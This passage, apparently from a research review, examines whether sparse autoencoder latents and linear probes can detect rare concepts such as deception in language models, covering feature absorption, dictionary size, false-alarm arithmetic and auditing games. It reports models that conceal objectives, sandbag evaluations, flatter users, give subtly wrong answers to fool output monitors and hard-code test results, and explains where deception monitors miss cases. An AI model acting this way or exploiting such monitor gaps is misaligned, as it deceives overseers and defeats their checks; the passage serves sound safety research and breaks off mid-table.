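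Specialised training requires the auditor to know which subject to search. That is realistic for pathogens or explosives, where experts can supply sample texts, but much harder for a hidden goal, since the auditor may not know what the goal is about. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the initial sample, and suggest using it to detect deception. Samples of people deceiving one another are easy to find, but a search that starts from them will mostly return more human deception, which an ordinary dictionary probably covers already. The search also can't find examples of the model's own deception in text written before the model existed.

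### How reliable the rare latents are

A dictionary can contain a latent for a rare concept and still have learned it poorly. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked this by training SAEs several times on the same data with different random starting values. They matched each latent in one dictionary to a latent in another and measured how similar the directions were, with 1 meaning identical. These are the results for SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model:

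| Times the latent fires per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latents in the rarest group would have fired only about 50 to 1,200 times during training. Many probably had different meanings in different runs. A language model compared written descriptions of matched latents and rated how likely they were to have the same meaning. Pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1 out of 10, while pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. These figures may also overstate how well SAEs agree in general, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

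The frequencies in the table are for latents, not concepts, so a latent that rarely fires may represent a rare concept or may detect a common one poorly. Disagreement between runs also doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial features, it recovered the true directions almost perfectly (0.95), but two runs agreed less well (0.77) because several different latents could represent each feature well.

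For rare features, a shortage of latents is the more likely cause. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained an SAE with only 80 latents on artificial data containing 800 features, divided into ten groups of differing frequency. The number of latents that matched each group was proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power of about 1.4. A group half as common as another therefore got only about 38% as many latents. The SAE also recovered the common groups' features most accurately.

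These results fit the suspicion of the reviewer who could trace only 7 of 22 safety-related latents from one Claude dictionary to another. Latents that reappear in several runs are more trustworthy, but an auditor who kept only those would discard many of the rare ones. If each run has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain rare feature, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once, but two runs have only a 4% chance of both finding it. Pooling dictionaries would make a rare latent more likely to turn up, but it would also give auditors many more unreliable latents to check.

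Labels written by people offer a check that doesn't depend on agreement between SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matches latents to such labels, subtracting an untrained SAE's score to allow for accidental matches. It then tests whether the matched latents respond correctly when an edited image changes one attribute, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted. For one SAE design trained on bird photographs, the match with people's labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The paper recommends dictionaries of moderate size. In the matching test, linear probes trained on the same image data did much better than every SAE, even when up to three latents could count as a match for one attribute, so the data contained information that no small group of latents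 had isolated.

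## Whether larger dictionaries isolate a concept or break it up

A larger dictionary can use its extra latents for concepts that a smaller one lacked, or for narrower versions of concepts the smaller one already had. Templeton and colleagues found both in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. San Francisco had one latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and nothing nearby in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

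An auditor whose dictionary has no latent for deception should train a larger one if deception, like earthquakes, gets its own latent only in larger dictionaries. But if deception splits the way San Francisco did, a larger dictionary might replace one useful latent with eleven narrower ones, some with labels that don't mention deception.

### How much of a larger dictionary is new

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test whether a latent from a larger dictionary adds information to a smaller one or repeats what is already there. The researchers added latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error falls when a latent adds new information and rises when it repeats old information, because the combined dictionary then adds the same thing twice.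 In the GPT-2 dictionaries they studied, latents usually lowered the error if their direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers counted those as novel.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger one were novel. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing close to it. The other 879 resembled latents that the smaller dictionary already had. Since the larger dictionary had only 768 extra latents, most of the growth went to new information. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only a third of latents are novel after a doubling, but that still equals two thirds of the latents added. These dictionaries are tiny, though, and one that lacks "make sure" is still missing many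 common concepts, so the share of novel latents could be different at 34 million.

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would give a canonical list of a model's features. Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no item breaks down into smaller ones). The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether latents in large dictionaries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

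The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to combine concepts that a small dictionary represents separately.

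The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the rest may include something specific to Einstein. The researchers studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as Claude's. A latent that isn't atomic can still be a good detector, like the giraffe latent in the animal-drawing example.

### How absorption leaves a gap

Feature absorption is a bigger problem for detection. It occurs when a general latent stops firing on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

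Take a general concept that is present on 25% of tokens and a specific one that is present on 5%, always together with the general one. Their directions, $g$ and $s$, have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE has two latents and can use them in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first latent | $g$ | $g$ |
| Direction of the second latent | $s$ | $g+s$ |
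| Fires when only the general concept is present (20% of tokens) | First | First |
| Fires when both are present (5% of tokens) | First and second | Second only |
| Active latents on an average token | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption gives the same perfect reconstruction with fewer active latents, so training favours it. But the first latent, which still looks like a detector for the general concept, now misses a fifth of the concept's occurrences.

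Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. It learned separate latents when the concepts occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when the specific concept occurred only with the general one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that TopK training also favors the absorbed version, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another under the limit on active latents.

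The extreme case is complete splitting. If commas, full stops and every other kind of punctuation mark each have their own latent, a general punctuation latent is redundant and may disappear.

The example also suggests when gaps should appear. Absorption saves 0.05 active latents per token, which is the frequency of the specific concept, so the pressure to absorb is weaker for rarer cases. A case can be absorbed only if it has its own latent. If the dictionary is too small to have one, the general latent should keep firing on that case. A larger dictionary has latents for rarer cases, and each can create a new gap.

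Sparsity can also push the other way, towards one shared latent for several narrow concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculated when it pays. Suppose $k$ narrow concepts are active together, each differs from a shared direction by a residual of length $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while one shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

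$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 simulated settings. So a strong enough penalty could make an SAE merge flattery and exaggeration into one latent if the two often occurred together and had similar directions.

### A gap in a deception monitor

Suppose a company monitors its coding assistant with a latent for deception from a large dictionary trained on ordinary text. The dictionary also has a latent for false reports that a program passed its tests. Such reports make up 1% of the deception in ordinary text, and the specific latent activates on them instead of the deception latent.

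Suppose a company monitors a coding assistant using the deception latent from a large dictionary, and the dictionary also has a more specific latent that fires in its place on false reports of software test results. When the company tests the monitor on ordinary text, where the deception involves things like adultery and insurance fraud, the deception latent fires on 99% of the examples. But if 900 of the assistant's 1,000 deceptive messages are false test reports, the monitor will catch at most 100 of the 1,000. Searching the labels for "deception" may not turn up the specific latent, because its label could be "software test results". With a smaller dictionary that lacked this latent, the monitor might have caught nearly all the deceptive messages.

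The SAE still retains the information. On a false test report, the activation is $g+s$, and its reading along $g$ is 1, the same as for any other lie, so a linear probe in that direction would detect it. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, the general latent's decoder direction remained correct even though its encoder had learned to exclude some cases. An auditor could therefore read the activations along the decoder direction instead of relying on when the latent fires.

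### Evidence from first letters

To measure absorption in language models, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check for every token. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give that letter, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary matched the probes.

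One latent in the third layer looked like a good detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

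The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe. The model was getting the first letter from a latent that anyone reading labels would have taken to represent "short".

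Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if the probe classified the letter correctly, none of the main latents for that letter activated, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token.

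That count is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents jointly represent the concept and cases in which the main latent fires weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that includes partial absorption and applies it to families of concepts as well as letters. Partial absorption matters for monitoring because the weakened latent can still fire, but too weakly to reach an alarm threshold.

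Spelling is very different from deception because it is present in every word, and thousands of words have their own latents that can absorb it. Chanin and colleagues still warn against assuming that a latent fully tracks deceptive behaviour, and absorption may explain some of the passages that the brain-science latent in Claude 3 Sonnet missed. Nobody has measured how much absorption affects latents for deception.

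Splitting by itself did less harm. One dictionary had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, but both were easy to recognise, and together they would have made a good detector.

### Too few active latents

Like dictionary size, L0 can spoil a latent. L0 is the number of latents that engineers allow to be active on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the common assumption that a lower L0 only makes reconstruction less accurate in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).

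In one experiment, researchers generated artificial data from 50 features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with L0 (the average number of latents active per input) set to 5, 11 and 18. The SAE recovered the true features at 11 and many of them at 18, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. An SAE with too few active latents to represent everything present can reconstruct its input more accurately if each latent also includes a little of the features that tend to occur with its main feature, and a negative amount of those that tend not to. In the researchers' illustration, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

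A deception latent with this fault might include some of the crime direction, which would make it fire on honest court reports. It might also include a negative component of the software documentation direction, which would make it less likely to fire on a lie about code.

With L0 at 5, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, so an engineer choosing between them by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully fix the dictionary either. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

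Nobody knows the true number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by looking for the number of active latents at which the latents' directions overlap least, since mixing concepts makes the directions more similar. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap began to rise sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes built on a few latents also worked best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Weng and colleagues also found the most safety-related latents at a limit of 200, though they tried only a few settings on a different model.

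The figure of 200 is approximate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the overlap measure mainly for ruling out settings that are far too low, and they suspect that one setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents came from dictionaries with only 25 to 100 active latents. An auditor who needs to detect several concepts may not find one setting that suits them all.

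### Training that protects general latents

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption with Matryoshka SAEs. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents. During training, the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss was the sum of the errors at these four sizes and for the full dictionary.

To see why this helps, suppose the smallest dictionary in the earlier example has room for the general latent but not the specific one. When both concepts are present, the activation is $g+s$, and the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Leaving the general latent off to save an active latent in the full dictionary now increases the error in the smallest one.

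In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily, because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and a female-words latent that still fired on both.

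The improvement was large in Gemma 2 2B too. With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three on average. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

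The design protects a general concept only if it is common enough to get a latent in one of the smaller dictionaries. Deception in general might be common enough, but a latent for altering pathogens would probably be among the last 35,000, where latents for particular techniques could still absorb parts of the concept.

Jin and colleagues used a different approach, which they published in June 2026. Ordinary penalties treat each token separately, so they can't detect that a latent fires on some examples of a concept and not on others. The new penalty looks at a whole batch of tokens. For a latent and the latent whose direction is most similar, it is

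$$\rho^2\left(\|z_1\| + \|z_2\|\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions (counted as 0 if negative), and $\|z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activities over the batch.

In a batch of 100 tokens from the earlier example, 20 contain only the general concept and 5 contain both. With separate latents, the part in brackets is $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5}=7.2$. With absorption, it is $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}=7.6$, so absorption is now penalized more. Multiplying by $\rho^2$ widens the difference, because the separate directions are at right angles and incur no penalty, while the absorbed ones have a $\rho^2$ of 0.5.

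These are the absorption rates on first letters for dictionaries with 100 active latents per token. The Gemma figures are averages of five training runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in two of the three models, but the new penalty preserved Gemma's predictions slightly better. The ordinary SAE for Qwen3 8B had almost no absorption, at least at the one layer the researchers tested, so high rates in one model don't imply high rates in another.

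Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents can still be redundant and can change between training runs. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B seven times, each time carrying over the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token. A core of 197 latents survived the last two rounds.

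Such a core is unlikely to include a rare but dangerous concept. The researchers scored each latent by a high percentile of its effect across tokens, and gave the 99th as an example. At that percentile, a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however large its effect is when it fires.

### Whether rare concepts suffer more absorption

Jin and colleagues' penalty is strongest for latents that are often active, so they checked whether rare features had more absorption. They compared how common each of the 26 letters was with its absorption rate in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

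They found no sign that absorption was worse for rare letters. Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 0.1. The rank correlation between letter frequency and absorption was 0.40 (p = 0.04), which means common letters had slightly more absorption. The ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

This counts against the simple explanation that rarity causes absorption, and the worked example suggests why rarer concepts might even be absorbed less. Many common words begin with a common letter such as S. Each of those words can have its own latent that takes over some of the letter's cases, whereas few words that begin with X are common enough for that.

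Still, 26 features is a small sample, and even the letter X begins words far more often than once in a million tokens. The test also measured how common the general feature was, whereas the monitor in the deception example failed because of a rare specific case within a common general concept. Testing for that would require comparing words that start with the same letter. If the worked example is right, the words most at risk are those just common enough to have their own latent.

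### What an auditor should watch

A single latent is most useful when it fires. A deception latent that is active on a suspicious message gives the auditor a reason to look more closely, but an inactive one doesn't rule out deception, because a narrower latent may have absorbed the case. The missed cases can look arbitrary, as "short" did among words that start with S.

Watching a group of latents would close some of these gaps, but the auditor has to choose the group. One option is to include every latent whose direction overlaps with the concept's. Chanin and colleagues required a cosine of only 0.025 when they counted absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, about 12% of random directions would pass that test, or around 1,900 latents in a dictionary of 16,384. A group that large would raise alarms constantly. Chanin and colleagues avoided this by also measuring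 each latent's effect on the model's answer, but that requires a question with a known answer. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would exclude nearly all chance matches and still include the "short" latent, though it could miss latents that overlap less with the concept.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes, which takes little extra compute for an auditor who already has a large one. The two smaller Claude dictionaries together have 16% as many latents as the largest, so training them on the same amount of text would add about 16% to the training compute. The auditor could then look for texts on which the small dictionary's deception latent fires and the large dictionary's doesn't, and check which of the large dictionary's latents are active there instead. This comparison would show that the large dictionary's deception latent misses false test reports, provided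 that the small dictionary's deception latent is reliable and the texts include such a report. It would help much less with a concept like altering pathogens, which may be too rare for the small dictionary to have a latent for it.

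## How well audits and probes find rare concepts

Even a latent that fires on every instance of its concept helps an auditor only if the concept appears in the text the auditor examines. Text containing a rare concept is hard to collect, and a detector for such a concept must be extremely accurate for most of its alarms to be true.

### How much text an audit needs

Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens. If tokens were independent, a sample of $n$ tokens would contain no example of the feature with probability

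$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once requires $n$ to be about $3/p$. For a feature that is active on one token in a billion, that is about 3 billion tokens, or the text of more than 20,000 novels.

Real tokens aren't independent, which usually means the auditor needs more text. If each relevant passage, such as one about altering a virus, activated the feature on 20 tokens, the passages would be a twentieth as common as the active tokens, and the auditor would need 20 times as much text. The auditor also has to notice the feature. At 300 active latents per token, 3 billion tokens produce 900 billion activations, and about three of them would belong to the feature.

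The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure, for instance by making a tool fail. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had done. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in none of the 472 runs on which the judge reached a verdict, but its true rate on tasks like these could still be as high as 3/472, or about one run in 160. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 25% of its runs, so eleven runs would have given a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

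### False alarms

Suppose one response in a million is deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of deceptive responses and 0.1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it will raise 0.95 true alarms on average and 1,000 false ones. In general, if $p$ is now the share of responses that are deceptive, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the honest ones, the share of alarms that are true is

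$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Raising $s$ barely helps, because even a detector that never missed a deceptive response would raise about a thousand false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, $f$ would have to be about one in a million, as low as the frequency of the deception. Confirming that $f$ was that low would take about 3 million responses that the auditor knew to be honest, with no false alarms.

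A thousand false alarms may be manageable in an audit, which may need only one confirmed example. At five minutes each, people could read a thousand flagged responses in about 83 hours. But a company that monitored 100 million responses a day would face 100,000 false alarms.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors with these rates and unrelated errors would agree on 0.9 true alarms and one false alarm per million responses, far fewer false alarms than either would raise alone. But errors often have a common cause. For example, a request for a spy story could set off both a deception latent and a deception probe.

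### What prompting changes

Auditors rarely have to accept the frequency at which a concept comes up in ordinary use, because they can prompt for it. The detector in this table is the same in every row:

| Share of responses with the concept | Responses needed for a 95% chance of at least one | True alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are true |
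|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 95,000 | 900 | 99% |

Specialised SAEs exploit the same effect when researchers enrich their training text with a chosen subject.

Prompting works best for finding dangerous knowledge. An auditor can test whether a model can explain how to alter a pathogen, however rarely users ask about it. For behaviour, auditors also need to know how often it occurs. An auditor who instructs a model to lie confirms that it can, but doesn't learn how often it lies without being told to.

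Prompting also requires the auditor to know roughly what to ask for, so it doesn't help with a hidden goal that depends on a phrase nobody has guessed.

### Checking a latent for a rare concept

Rarity can also prevent researchers from testing a latent they already have. Anthropic's July 2024 study of sensitivity had to leave out the Golden Gate Bridge latent because it was too rare in the study's 160,000 snippets (about 20 million tokens).

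Estimating a sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 100 examples of the concept. A sample of 160,000 snippets contains that many only if the concept appears in at least one snippet in 1,600. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, finding 100 examples would take about 100 billion tokens of text, and a language model would have to rate all of it for relevance. It is a bad sign that even the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, one of the most famous structures in the world, went untested.

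The study's other three concepts were common enough to allow a more useful comparison. For all three, the researchers counted how many highly relevant snippets each latent in the dictionary fired on. The latents they had originally highlighted ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, far from the best. For tourist attractions, a different latent, which responds to the history of such places, fired on every snippet rated nine or ten for relevance. For brain science, the most sensitive latent seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, so it would also fire on plenty of research unrelated to the brain.

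An auditor might therefore do better to collect examples of a concept and see which latents respond than to search the labels. This would get around bad labels and some of the gaps that absorption leaves, but it requires examples, and a rare concept has few.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test a whole audit by training a model to misbehave and asking people to work out how. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, meaning that it could prompt the model but not examine its insides, as *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an article from the research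 organisation FAR.AI, notes.

This suggests that access mattered, but four teams provide only weak evidence, and counting teams doesn't show how much SAEs contributed apart from the other tools.

An independent researcher later used a public SAE with 65,536 latents to look for traces of concealment in an open copy of that model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one hiding the objective and one admitting it. After correcting for the number of latents tested, the researcher reported that 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers. None of the examples described was an obvious deception latent. One fired on stock phrases in which an AI describes what it is designed to do, and another on answers that praise the question and then drift away from it.

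That fits the Secret Agenda experiments, in which latents with deception in their labels mostly did not activate during lies. The comparison is of limited use for detection, though. It measured average activity, so it doesn't show how many individual answers the latents would classify correctly. For the latent that fires on praise, about half of the difference was already present in the original Llama model, which had no training to conceal. Some of the latents may only track how evasive answers are worded, which an auditor could see by reading the answers. The comparison also needed thousands of confessions, which nobody has for a goal that is still secret.

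The UK AI Security Institute and several partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors received five models, two of which hid their true abilities on some tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from random guessing. Deception probes gave consistently high scores for one of the two sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms on harmless behavior in other models, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

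The auditors compared each model's probe scores with its scores on a small set of ordinary conversations, which made one innocent model look suspicious. This false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. A threshold for rare events depends on the extreme scores of ordinary text, and a small sample contains few of them.

The researchers tried SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging, and were divided on whether SAEs would have helped. Some of the most active latents in the two sandbagging models looked suspicious, including ones related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active latent in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't sandbagging, was one for refusing unethical requests, even though the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging.

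The most effective method was to train the model on a single correct worked example, which didn't require finding a concept. This restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that kind of test. It exposed one of the two models during the game and would probably have exposed the other if the auditors had had time to try it on the right test. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

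### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can play the same game twice. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations on AI safety, and had been given extra training not to admit to it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

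The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box ones that used a helper model to generate many varied prompts. One of these, which made the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Supporters of dictionaries hope they will provide such clues to subjects the auditor hadn't thought of. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations,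 led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools did so in 15.

In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool surfaced latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have followed up on the latents, so part of the SAEs' poor results reflects the agent rather than the dictionary.

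The SAE tool was also poorly suited to finding anything rare. It recorded latents on 50 generic prompts, took the 50 most active at each token, and discarded tokens where these had no common theme. One of the hidden behaviours was to plant flaws in reward functions, and a model might not activate any relevant latent until someone asks it to write a reward function. If the tool found no such latent, that would be little evidence that the dictionary lacked one. However, all 14 behaviours were frequent once the right subject came up, and a behaviour that appeared in only one in a thousand relevant conversations would have been much harder to confirm with any of these tools.

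These results seem to conflict with the FAR.AI article's claim that methods using a model's internals are the more promising way to detect deception. The article argues that a model can't keep up a strategic lie without representing the truth somewhere, and that a simple probe, unlike another language model, has no goals that might lead it to collude. That may be right for strategic deception, but most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are habits, and a model can flatter people without representing anything it is hiding.

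### Deception probes

An auditor using a probe doesn't need a dictionary that contains the right latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall gain from adding SAE latents to ordinary probes on 113 tasks. Those tasks didn't involve rare events, so the false-alarm rates of deception probes are more relevant here.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They trained it on simple facts that a model stated when told to be honest or dishonest, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, while the probe scored whole responses by averaging their token scores. With the threshold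 corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

Catching 73% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate is good by the standards of the field. But if one response in a million were deceptive, a detector with those rates would raise about 14,000 false alarms for each deceptive response it caught.

Probes can detect deception that monitors miss when they read only the output. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, but linear probes on the activations reliably detected the dishonesty. The researchers also steered models with the probes' directions, which is some evidence that the models use what the probes found. Because this deception occurs in response to harmful requests, an auditor can run the probe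 only on those responses, which raises the frequency of the concept much as prompting does.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest example of how a probe can look excellent and still be of little use for rare events. They trained probes to detect false claims in agents' reports and summarised their accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe for false claims scored 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. This is how many of the 37 deceptive runs it caught at different thresholds:

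| False alarms per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are per turn, and a run in this benchmark averages 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. If one run in a thousand were deceptive, the probe would then flag nearly 800 honest runs for every deceptive run it caught. The percentages are also rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs, of which 18.9% is seven.

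The researchers couldn't read Gemini's activations, so they replayed its transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore detects information in GLM's activations, which could include a visible mismatch between a tool's error message and the final report. It can't detect an intention of Gemini's that left no trace in the transcript.

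### Too few real lies to learn from

If one response in a million is deceptive, finding 100 natural examples means checking about 100 million responses. Researchers instead create examples, usually by telling a model to lie, but a probe trained on them may not detect lies the model tells without being told to.

Cooney and colleagues tested this hope directly. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed that the user was a woman. Asked to translate a sentence into French, it chose feminine word endings, but asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief, because a model that has merely learned to recite a false answer may not be lying in any meaningful sense. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector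 catches and the share of honest answers that it clears:

| Detector | When told to lie | When trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probes still carried some information, since the first had an AUROC of 0.75 and guessing would score 0.5. Much of the problem was that a threshold chosen on ordinary chat was no longer suitable. An auditor could correct the threshold with examples of the model's real lies, but an auditor who already had those examples would have less need for the probe.

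The first probe and the classifier also did badly when the researchers instructed a model to conceal the user's gender without training it to do so, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the instructed model and got worse only after training. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a score of 0.82, but this was partly because the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

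*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the probes had largely learned to detect whether the model followed instructions rather than whether it was deceptive. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The model replies with either the right number in round brackets or the wrong number in square ones. A probe for truth should score the first reply higher. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored the second moderately or much higher, because the honest answers in their training data had usually also followed the user's instructions. The eighth got this test right but was unreliable elsewhere.

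They also had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with 1 meaning that a probe always ranked true answers above false ones and 0 that it always did the reverse:

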